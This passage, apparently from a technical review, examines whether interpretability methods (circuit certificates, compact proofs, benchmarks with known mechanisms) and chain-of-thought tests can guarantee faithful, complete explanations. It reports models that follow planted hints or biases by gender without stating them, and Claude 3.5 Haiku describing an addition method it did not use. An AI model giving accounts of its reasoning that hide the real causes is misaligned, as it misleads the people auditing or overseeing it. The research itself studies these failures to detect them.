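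These certificates establish that a circuit can reproduce the output, within a tolerance and over a region. They do not establish that the circuit contains every component that affects the output. The XOR network, for example, has five subset-minimal circuits: {v₁} and the four pairs that combine one component from {v₂, v₃} with one from {v₄, v₅}. A method that returns {v₁} has found the smallest possible circuit, but flipping any of the other components in the full network also flips its output.

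The tolerance can also hide causes. The network from the previous section that adds three numbers has two units, a and b, and outputs a/2 + b, where b = z. Suppose we keep only a in the circuit and fix b at 5. The circuit's output then differs from the network's by |z − 5|. With a tolerance of 1, the circuit is certified for every x and y as long as z stays between 4 and 6, even though it leaves out b, which is as much a cause of the output as a.

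Certificates over patched values have a similar limitation, because those values come from images almost identical to the original. A circuit can leave out a unit that is essential to recognising a digit, since the unit's patched value hardly differs from its normal one. In one run, Hadad and colleagues obtained an *empty* circuit that passed both checks, which they excluded from the results as vacuous. The combined check can therefore succeed just because the network's output barely changes in the region, even when the circuit contains nothing that produced the output.

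The certificates come closer to the basic guarantee. If a circuit is locally minimal, removing any one component pushes its output outside the tolerance somewhere in the region, so every component makes some difference within the circuit, though perhaps a small one. A single greedy pass ensures this only if the check is monotonic, because otherwise a component that was necessary when tested may become unnecessary later. A component may also remain only because the verifier ran out of time before proving that it could be removed.

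### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even with faster verifiers, finding a small circuit can be hard. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that, for networks made of fully connected layers, it is NP-hard to find a circuit within a given size limit that gives the same output as the full network on a single input. Checking a candidate takes one run, but even a network with 34 units has about 17 billion subsets to choose from.

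Many related problems are also NP-hard or, like feature relevancy, harder. Several stay hard for shallow networks, and several have no efficient algorithm guaranteed to come close to the best answer. These are worst-case results, so they do not rule out methods that work well on the networks people train. But without further assumptions, a fast method should not be described as guaranteed to find the smallest circuit.

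Quasi-minimal circuits are much easier to find. With the units in some order, binary search finds a point where removing all the units before it preserves the output, but removing the next one as well breaks it. This takes about 20 tests for a network with a million units. It proves that one unit is indispensable to the remaining circuit, but most of that circuit's other units may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues suggest this helps explain why some circuits look faithful in experiments but fail on other inputs.

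They also define a *necessary* circuit, the set of units that all minimal circuits share. This set can miss every cause. In the XOR network, for example, the minimal circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} share no units, so the necessary circuit is empty.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy, rather than that a circuit matches the network. They judge an explanation by how much it shortens the proof.

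Each of 151 small transformers was trained to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models. This proof takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and requires no understanding of the model.

Each model has one attention head, which gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. On average, the weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1. In the sequence 10, 12, 3, 11, the number 12 therefore gets about 73% of the attention, and the model returns 12.

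Gross and colleagues used the model's structure to prove that it handles a sequence correctly if it handles certain simpler sequences correctly. Each simpler sequence has the same maximum and last number as the original, and at most one other value from it. Checking only the simpler sequences takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than before, and still proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

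Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation, for example by assuming that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number. The best of these take about 2²¹ operations but prove an accuracy of only 70.2%. Because the assumption is only approximately true, the proof has to allow for the error.

The proof assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the values that would most reduce the model's accuracy, a procedure Gross and colleagues call *pessimal ablation*. Patching experiments instead replace the unexplained parts with particular values, which may happen to be harmless. The theorem therefore remains true even if the explanation omits a component, though the omission can weaken it. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound tended to be tighter for models whose attention was closer to the simple pattern.

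The bound therefore helps measure how much an explanation has missed. If a short proof establishes an accuracy close to the model's true accuracy, the unexplained parts cannot matter much to that accuracy. But the theorem is about performance, so it provides neither of Baron's guarantees. The proof that runs the model on every input gives the tightest bound but explains nothing. A short proof may also group several causes together without identifying them, as long as their combined effect is small.

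Proofs are hard to extend to larger models mainly because small errors accumulate in the worst-case bound. Gross and colleagues replaced each matrix in the attention calculation with a simple approximation. Each approximation was good, but the worst possible combination of the errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof no longer established anything useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate in practice. If so, a researcher could understand a large model well and still be unable to turn that understanding into a short proof. They mention one alternative, arguing from typical errors instead of the worst case, but this would give up the guarantee.

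*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) sets out criteria for good mechanistic explanations and discusses compact proofs as one way to judge them. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Gross and others have since extended this line of work to networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical tasks that includes clock arithmetic.

### What a run of successes proves

Sampling cannot show that an explanation is always right, but it can limit how often it is wrong. Suppose an explanation method fails on a share p of the cases an auditor might draw. The probability that n independent draws all succeed is

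(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, since ln 20 ≈ 3.0. An auditor who sees n successes and no failures can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 successes the limit is 0.1%. Three successes, as for the sampled circuits above, provide almost no evidence, because the exact limit is 63%.

The formula does not depend on the model's size, so the same 3,000 trials are enough for a model that scores loan forms or a large language model. This is the main advantage over a verifier. However, the conclusion applies only to the distribution from which the auditor drew the cases, so it no longer applies if a bank's applicants change. As with sampled interchange interventions, the failures may also be concentrated in one group. A group that makes up 0.05% of applicants could receive a false explanation every time.

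The auditor must also choose the explanation method before drawing the cases. If a developer tries 20 methods on the same cases and reports one that never failed, there are 20 chances for a bad method to pass by luck. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the limit must rise to ln(400)/n, or about 6/n.

The auditor also needs a reliable way to tell whether each trial succeeded. This is easy for the basic guarantee if the method reports changes that reverse a decision, because the auditor can undo them one at a time and rerun the model. Testing completeness takes much more computation, since the auditor needs the full list of causes for that case, and deciding whether a single feature belongs on the list can be NP-hard. Sampling reduces the number of cases to check, but it doesn't make each check easier.

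### The region in which an explanation stays valid

An explanation of one decision may also apply to similar inputs. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the largest region in which it does, using only the model's inputs and outputs. Their method, Ecertify, works with explanations that make predictions, such as the linear equation that LIME fits around an input. If g is the model and e the explanation, the *fidelity* at an input x is

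1 − |g(x) − e(x)|.

Ecertify searches for the widest cube around the original input in which fidelity never drops below a threshold, such as 0.75. It picks a width and queries the model at random points in the cube. If it finds a point below the threshold, it tries a smaller cube, and otherwise a larger one. A more elaborate version concentrates its queries near the points with the lowest fidelity so far, which helps when the input has thousands of features.

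Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that if violations fill a share F of the region, the chance that Q uniform queries miss all of them is at most e^(−QF), which is the same calculation as before. Such a certificate therefore means that violations are probably rare in the cube, but it doesn't rule them out.

The difference can be large when there are many features. In one artificial test with ten features, the correct half-width was 0.1. With 10,000 queries, two versions of Ecertify averaged 0.1 and the third averaged 0.117. A ten-dimensional cube that is 17% too wide has nearly five times the correct volume.

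Knowledge about the model can replace some of the sampling. Suppose the model's output changes by at most l per unit of distance and the linear explanation has slope s. If the two agree at the original input, they can differ by at most (l + s) times the distance from it. With l = 1, s = 0.75 and a tolerance of 0.25, the explanation is certain to hold up to a distance of 0.25/1.75, or about 0.14, without querying the model.

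Dhurandhar and colleagues reused explanations within these regions to cover a dataset of credit applications with less than 20% of the queries that LIME would otherwise need. They also found that LIME's explanations usually held over wider regions than SHAP's.

A wide region does not make the explanation causally correct, because fidelity measures only whether its predictions are accurate enough. The features vary independently within the cube, so a large weight on a feature that the model ignores would soon make the predictions too inaccurate, but a small weight could keep the error within the tolerance everywhere. The explanation would then include a false cause. It could also omit a real but weak cause and stay within the tolerance.

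### Circuits that survive changes to the data

Circuit discovery usually begins with a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and adding or removing a few examples can change the resulting circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against this. They delete each example with probability 0.6, run an existing discovery method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit if there is strong statistical evidence that the method would select it more than 95% of the time. They reuse earlier computations, so the whole procedure takes about 2.4 times as much computation as a single run.

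To see why this gives a guarantee, suppose someone adds one photograph. In 60% of the runs, the procedure deletes it again, and those runs look just like runs on the original set. The added photograph can therefore lower a component's support by at most 40 percentage points, from above 95% to above 55%, which is still a majority. In general, if p is the probability of deletion and τ the required support, the majority survives r additions, deletions or substitutions as long as

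pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ.

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this allows only one change. Allowing five at the same threshold would require deleting about 89% of the examples in each run, so the method works better with large sets.

Anani and colleagues state a stronger result, that the certified decision itself stays the same, but this does not seem to follow. Suppose the discovery method drops a component whenever one particular photograph is present. Adding that photograph lowers the component's support from 100% to 60%. The component keeps its majority but falls below the 95% threshold, so a new run of the procedure would leave it out.

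Either way, the certificate guarantees that an explanation is stable, not that it is correct. A discovery method that always returned the same irrelevant neurons would receive a perfect certificate. Anani and colleagues warn that people could mistake certified explanations for complete accounts of a model, when the guarantee covers only limited changes to one set of examples.

The paper presents the accuracy of its certified circuits as evidence that they capture the right concept. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, these circuits kept about a third of an image classifier's components and labelled 95% of the images correctly, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full model. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits labelled 94% correctly and the full model 7%.

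These circuits explain the full model poorly on the difficult photographs. If the model is right on 7% of the images and the circuits on 94%, they must disagree on at least 87%. The circuits' accuracy is also easy to inflate, because each circuit is tested only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. The results for GPT-2 small are more convincing. Both the certified circuit and the ordinary one matched the full model's perfect accuracy on the task with John and Mary, but the certified circuit used 13% of the model's connections and the ordinary one used 30%.

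### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, test circuits against three ideals:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
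- *Minimality*: removing any connection should matter more than removing a connection that the researchers added at random.

The independence test is the most relevant to completeness. If the rest of the model still does better on the examples where the full model does better, the circuit has missed something that carries information about the task.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. Two come from small transformers whose weights a compiler set to carry out a known program, and the other four come from trained models.

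| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled program 1 | passed | passed | passed |
| Compiled program 2 | passed | passed | passed |
| Repeating earlier text (induction) | failed | passed | passed |
| John and Mary | failed | failed | failed |
| Choosing a later year | failed | failed | failed |
| Completing code documentation | failed | failed | passed |

The circuits from trained models were still far better than random parts of the network. Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the connections from two of them with little effect on how well the circuits approximated the model.

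The failures are more informative than the passes, because each test assumes that the circuit is ideal and fails it only given strong evidence against that. A circuit can therefore pass because the sample was too small to reveal a fault, whereas under the 3/n rule a small sample gives a weak guarantee. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit could differ greatly from the model on every input and still pass if it did better on half of them and worse on the other half.

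## Experiments that compare circuits with known mechanisms

Two circuits with almost nothing in common can both reproduce a network's behaviour, so a circuit's good performance does not show which parts of the network produce that behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software package for finding and testing circuits, ran six discovery methods on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. One method's circuit got a perfect score when the researchers set everything outside it to zero, but none of its top attention heads belongs to the published circuit. The method that recovered the most published heads, two-thirds of them, scored only 0.217 on the same test.

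Nobody knows for certain which of these circuits is right, since the published one is itself a hypothesis and failed all three of Shi and colleagues' statistical tests. Some researchers therefore build networks whose mechanism they know in advance, so that they can count both the false connections a method reports and the real connections it omits.

### How to build a network with a known mechanism

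*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, so the mechanism is known exactly. However, *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that compiled networks are quite unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they never store several concepts in the same units. A discovery method could do well or badly on them for reasons that don't apply to other networks.

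Gupta and colleagues instead trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. Of these circuits, 85 came from compiled programs, and the last is a simplified version of the John and Mary circuit. The training rewards a network when interchange interventions, or swaps, have the effects that its intended circuit predicts.

Ordinary interchange training can leave units outside the intended circuit affecting the output. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 using a single unit, a = 3x. Training might also produce the units b = x and c = −x, with the output a + b + c + 2. The output is correct for every x, and swapping a has the predicted effect, because b and c cancel each other out. But b and c each still affect the output, and ordinary interchange training doesn't prevent this because it never intervenes on them. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the output when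 they swap a component outside the intended circuit. They trained their main models until swaps inside and outside the circuit gave the right result on every validation example.

The mechanism of such a network is known only as far as these swaps can test it. A component outside the circuit may still contribute a constant amount, which a swap doesn't reveal. Gupta and colleagues found that setting some outside components to zero affected the output, and they acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true. The penalty also covers one outside component at a time, so it could miss an effect that appears only when two change together, as can happen with the backups involved in self-repair.

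### How much of the mechanism current methods find

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods by counting the false and missing connections on 16 InterpBench networks. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps. CircuitLasso, the paper's own method, fits a sparse regression to recorded activations without intervening.

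| Method | Reported connections that are real | Real connections reported | False connections per network | Missed connections per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 51% | 30% | 0.85 | 2.23 |
| EAP-IG | 85% | 49% | 0.54 | 1.65 |
| CircuitLasso | 71% | 40% | 0.44 | 1.90 |

These circuits have only two to eight connections, but in every network, each method missed at least one on average. So none of the methods meets the complete guarantee, at least with the cut-offs used here. EAP-IG missed exactly one connection and added none in 11 of the 16 networks. This consistent shortfall may come from the cut-off or from the way the comparison represents circuits, and a small adjustment might remove much of it.

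The first column understates how well EAP and CircuitLasso do by the standard of the basic guarantee. Each seems to have reported nothing on three networks, and the average counts an empty report as 0% correct even though it contains no false causes. On the other 13 networks, about 87% of the connections CircuitLasso reported were real.

Measuring how well a method ranks the connections avoids the need to choose a cut-off. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a network to follow a known circuit for the task with John and Mary, then measured the probability that a method scores a random real connection above a random false one. This probability was 0.81 for the best method, a version of EAP-IG, and 0.44 for random scores. A probability below 1 means that no cut-off gives exactly the right circuit, so even the best method could not have met both guarantees on this network.

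Patching every connection separately, which measures each effect exactly instead of estimating it, scored only 0.28, so real connections tended to rank below false ones. Yet on GPT-2 small, the same method produced some of the circuits that best matched the full model's performance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run the method on too few examples because it is slow, and that the effect of removing one connection may not reliably predict the effect of removing many. The version of EAP-IG with the best overall performance scores across models and tasks reached 0.71 on the known circuit, slightly less than plain EAP. In both cases, a method's success at reproducing behaviour was a poor guide to its success at finding the mechanism.

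### When a score prefers the worse circuit

Better search methods may not solve this problem if the score used to choose between circuits is unreliable. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the score separately from the search. They used ten InterpBench networks and four tasks for which earlier studies had published circuits in ordinary trained models. In three of these tasks, GPT-2 small has to name the right person, choose a later year or complete an acronym. In the fourth, a small transformer has to complete code documentation.

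Their main faithfulness score F measures how close a circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's on 100 prompts. To compute it, one replaces the signals on all connections outside the circuit with values from another prompt (*resampling*), with average values or with zeros. The held-out measure Q is the share of 100 new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, always with resampling. (For the task with years, Q is the share of completions that name a later year.) If B and W are two circuits of the same size, F *misranks* them when

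Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

B reproduces the model's answers better on new prompts, but W gets the better score. Comparing only circuits of the same size ensures that neither does better just because it keeps more of the network.

Geng and colleagues first made circuits without a discovery method, by replacing between one component and 75% of the components in the published or known circuit. With resampling, F misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of circuits on the four trained-model tasks. With zeros, the share of misranked pairs on the task with years rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is worse than chance. In these misranked pairs, the circuit with the better score was on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate on the new prompts than the other circuit.

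They then compared circuits that four discovery methods had actually produced, in 30 runs per method and task. The methods were EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC (which tests connections by patching and prunes those that matter little) and Edge-SP (which learns which connections to keep). With resampling, the results were:

| Method | Misranked pairs, trained models | Average loss in Q | Misranked pairs, InterpBench | Average loss in Q |
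|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 7.2% | 0.3 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 2.5% | 0.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 8.4% | 0.3 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 16.2% | 0.1 points |

The losses here are small. With 100 prompts and three replacements for each, one point is about three of the 300 answers, so many of these rankings might change with a different set of prompts. F and Q also measure different things, since a circuit's probabilities can be closer overall to the model's even if it gives a different answer slightly more often. The misrankings with zeros are much harder to dismiss. Among the edited circuits for trained models, about two-thirds of those misrankings involve a loss of at least 5 points, compared with 12% under resampling.

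Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call *context distortion*. The components inside a circuit still compute normally, but they receive outside inputs that they would never receive in the full model. A circuit can then score well because it tolerates those inputs. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which F scored the worse circuit higher on both sets of prompts. They restored the full model's signals on some of the excluded connections, trying up to 50 random selections for each pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both the first set of prompts and the held-out set. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded connections was enough.

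This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the problem, because the circuits did not change. It would be more convincing if we also knew how often the same search turns correct rankings into wrong ones. Geng and colleagues do not propose restoration as a better score, because restored signals can carry information that the circuit could not have computed.

The study's quality measure, Q, also depends on patching, and it tests whether a circuit reproduces the model's answers, not whether it contains the right connections. On InterpBench, EAP-IG's circuits even had a higher average Q than the known circuit on nine of the ten networks, and tied with it on the tenth. EAP-IG's circuits may have contained the true mechanism, since the researchers had to add many connections to the known circuits to run them in this test, but Q alone cannot show whether they did. Geng and colleagues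 accept that they establish failures of ranking relative to behaviour, not errors about the mechanism. Their results count against using a high faithfulness score as evidence for either guarantee, but they don't measure how many causes a circuit gets wrong.

### Pathways that only an intervention uses

Some interventions change the output through a part of the network that plays no role on ordinary inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called the result an interpretability illusion and gave a simple example. A network copies its input x using three hidden units:

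h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x
output = 2h₂ + h₃.

The first unit has no effect on the output, the second is always zero, and the third passes the input to the output. Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. Replacing h₃ with its source value gives the correct output of 5. If we instead replace only the sum h₁ + h₂, it becomes 5 while the difference h₁ − h₂ stays at 1, so h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2. The output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A researcher might conclude that the first two units jointly store the input, although on ordinary inputs only the third carries it to the output.

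Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that records which of the two names comes first, in a layer that an earlier study had found unimportant for this task. Patching this direction alone reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer slightly increased it. They then removed the part of the direction that, like h₁ in the example, cannot affect the layer's output. This should make little difference if the direction is genuine, but the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the model's main stream of activations passed the same test, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

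Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They pointed out that the direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, and regarded this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that this measure understates the effect, because several components usually share a task and three of this strength would together change the answer.

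Wu and colleagues also applied the test to h₃, the genuine direction in the small network. After they removed the part of h₃ that cannot affect the output, patching gave 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ seemed to fail. The output was low because they patched with the remaining part, which is shorter than the original vector. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the whole remaining direction, which means restoring the vector to its full length. The output is then 5, and h₃ passes. The illusory direction also passes, because only one direction in this network affects the output, and the test ends up patching that direction in both cases. Wu and colleagues therefore seem right that the test is unreliable here, though for a different reason.

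The two sides agree about what the interventions do but disagree about whether a pathway that only an intervention activates is part of the mechanism. The answer depends on which interventions a definition of a cause allows. Baron's test lets a variable take any value, so h₂ = 0 is a cause of every output in the example. If a variable may take only the values it has on real inputs, h₂ is not a cause of anything. This narrower rule seems better for explaining why a network returned a particular output.

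Later work has made the dispute easier to test. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a *hidden pathway* as any part of a network that is inactive on natural inputs but influences behaviour under an intervention, and notes that some are harmless. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted such pathways in pretrained language models. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behave as before, but Liu knows exactly which interventions depend on them. When the planted pathways were visible in individual units, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes on a task about gender ran mainly through them. The method usually succeeded even when Liu barred it from the directions that the model really uses.

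This shows that a search for effective interventions will exploit hidden pathways where they exist, but not how common such pathways are in unaltered models. Liu also developed a test to detect interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism. It ranked such a success above a genuine one with a probability of 0.82 to 1.00, provided the hidden pathway produced unusual activity in individual units.

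An intervention can also exaggerate a real effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studies cases in which patching a learned part of a model's state changes the output more than patching the whole state. The paper proves that if one splits a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state has an opposing effect. In the paper's example, a small language model judges a film review. Patching a learned direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole state did, so the rest of the state must move it in the opposite direction by about twice the whole state's effect.

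Most of the excess came from how the method learned the direction. Distributed alignment search usually rewards larger effects, so it tends to choose parts that the rest of the state counteracts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the effect of the whole state just before the output, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. An excess does not prove that a reported cause is false, since two real causes can counteract each other, but a larger effect is not stronger evidence that a method has found the right part. Researchers can check for an excess in any network by also patching the whole state.

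### From built networks to trained ones

A single built network on which a method fails is enough to refute the claim that the method is always right. Gupta and colleagues also treat their benchmark, InterpBench, as a worst case, arguing that methods that fail on its small networks will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. That seems too strong, because a method might fail on InterpBench because of how its networks were made. They found that the networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because of the training that made the circuits exact, and this could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly.

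Success on InterpBench is even harder to generalize to models such as GPT-2 small. CircuitLasso made fewer false reports per InterpBench network than EAP-IG, although it looks only for statistical relationships between activations. When Yin and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". They call this link spurious and suggest that the two often appear in the same sentences. Each InterpBench network performs only one task, so there may be far fewer such coincidences to mislead a method.

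Error rates can also differ a lot between built and trained networks. With resampling, F misranked 18.0% of all the pairs from discovery methods on trained models, but only 8.7% on InterpBench. The tasks differed too, so how the networks were made may not explain the whole gap. Still, an auditor who measured the rate only on built networks would have expected about half as many errors as F made on trained ones.

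The 3/n rule does not help here, because the built networks are not a sample of large trained ones. Extending a result from InterpBench to a large language model requires an argument that the method's errors do not depend on the network's size, its training or how many tasks share its components. A verified circuit needs no such argument, because its certificate applies to the trained network itself, but verifiers can handle only small networks. Planting a known mechanism in a pretrained model, as Liu did, removes some of the differences between built networks and large trained ones. It can show whether a method finds the planted mechanism or is misled by it, but it cannot show that a report about the whole model is complete, because the rest of the model's mechanism remains unknown.

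## Tests of the reasons language models give for their answers

Suppose the bank gives the rejected applicant's form to a language model and asks for a decision with reasons. Basic certification would require every reason in the reply to have influenced the decision. Complete certification would require the reply to state everything that influenced the decision.

Reasons that a model writes after its answer can only describe what caused the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can both help cause the answer and describe the causes. It can lead the model to an answer while omitting whatever led the model to write it. Much of the disagreement about chains of thought comes from confusing their role as a cause with their role as a description.

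### Hints that go unmentioned

In the most common test, researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. If it doesn't, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer, so a single such case refutes complete certification. Basic certification could still hold, because every reason the model did state may also have affected the answer.

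In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct option was always in the same position. The models often picked that position on new questions too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, but they never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a 2025 paper by Barez, Wu and colleagues, reviewed this and later evidence, including a study by the AI developer Anthropic of two models trained to reason at length, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and R1 about 39%.

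Newer models still follow planted hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. *CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints, and only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint. A switch to a correct answer would be ambiguous, since the model might have solved the problem on its second attempt. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

Researchers usually have another language model judge whether a text acknowledges a hint. Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 reasoning texts from 12 models, and argued that the resulting rates are not an objective property of a model. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, checked their automated judge against their own readings. Only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These errors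 nearly cancel in the total, because the true number of acknowledgements would be about 1.16 times the number reported (0.36/0.31). The judge was therefore much better at estimating the overall rate than at identifying which explanations had left out the hint.

### Cutting and editing the reasoning

A second kind of test checks whether the answer depends on the chain of thought. In one version, researchers replace the whole chain of thought with three dots and let the model answer again. If the answer changes, the text as a whole mattered, but basic certification would require showing that every reason in it mattered.

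An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model might have reached the same answer by another route once the text was gone, even though it relied on the text in the original run. The but-for test misses Suzy's throw for the same reason. (If a separate solver computes the answer from the written steps, the answer depends on them by design.)

Another version retrains the model to forget one step of its chain of thought at a time, then checks whether the answer it gives without a chain of thought changes. Zaman and Srivastava count a chain of thought as faithful by this test if forgetting even one step changes that answer, so a chain with one real reason and nine invented ones could pass.

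A model's written reasoning sometimes contains direct evidence that the model did not use a stated step. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrongly calculated the longest side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. Anyone who followed the written calculation would have got a different answer. They also cite research by Jack Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the network, one set of features estimated the sum while others worked on the exact calculation. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. This explanation is a counterexample to basic certification for reasons given afterwards.

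### Incomplete or unfaithful

Barez and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They call a chain of thought faithful only if it follows sound reasoning, gives reasons on which the conclusion causally depends, and discloses all the relevant causes. The second and third conditions resemble guarantees of causal faithfulness and completeness. They accept, however, that a chain of thought can be useful without matching every internal computation. They are partly concerned with how people use chains of thought. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way of interpreting the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medicine.

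Zaman and Srivastava reply that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over many components, and a short text has to leave most of it out. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint. At least 80% of the chains of thought that followed a hint did not mention it. They then applied the other tests to these chains of thought. In many settings, replacing the text with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in some settings it did so in up to 60%. For one model, at least half of the texts that they could test by forgetting contained a step that mattered to the answer.

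Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many replies to the same question and measured the chance that at least one of k replies mentioned the hint. With the professor's hint, this chance was close to 90% for one model at k = 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. It hardly rose as k grew for hints hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares. They take the rise as a sign that the model could have reported the hint but usually left it out to save space.

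That may be right, but it doesn't help someone who receives a single reply. If each reply mentions the hint with probability q, the chance that at least one of 16 mentions it is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁶. This reaches 90% when q is only 13%, so the model could omit the hint from 87% of its replies and still score 90%.

Their strongest evidence comes from *mediation analysis*, which separates the influence that passes through the text from the influence that bypasses it. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model receives a particular question together with a particular chain of thought. Then

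direct effect = p(hinted, original) − p(original, original)
indirect effect = p(original, hinted) − p(original, original),

where "hinted" reasoning means the text the model wrote after seeing the hint. Both effects are averages over many questions. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.1 at first. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 0.3, while removing the hint but keeping the new reasoning raises it to 0.4. The direct effect is 0.2 and the indirect effect 0.3.

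Zaman and Srivastava applied this to texts that never mention the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on every set of questions. Metadata that gave away the answer mostly affected the answer directly, while black squares mostly affected it through the text. For a larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, the text written after seeing the metadata made the hinted answer *less* likely.

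These results show that the texts are not always rationalisations written after the model has reached an answer, but they don't show that the texts are accurate. A hint can lead a model to write a one-sided argument that then influences its answer, and a reader of that argument would not learn why it was one-sided. An indirect effect also doesn't show that each stated reason contributed to the answer.

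The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava seem right that an omission doesn't make the stated reasons false, and they do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful. But certifying an explanation as complete would require ruling out the omissions they call incompleteness. The evaluation organisation METR takes a third position in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, which treats a chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps the model with memory and planning. On this view, consistent faithfulness is a very high bar that most safety analyses may not need to meet. This supports reading chains of thought, but it gives no basis for guaranteeing that they are faithful or complete.

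### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

Hint tests look for one planted influence, whereas Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, examine the facts already in a question. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the 26-year-old woman over the 54-year-old man in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and skills but never gender.

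To do this systematically, they have a second language model list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and write versions in which one concept is changed or removed. They then compute two numbers for each concept C:

effect(C) = average distance between the model's answer probabilities before and after changing C
mention(C) = share of explanations that present C as an influence.

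The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The faithfulness score is the correlation between effects and mentions across concepts. Because each question has only a few concepts, Matton and colleagues estimate the scores with a statistical model that shares information between questions.

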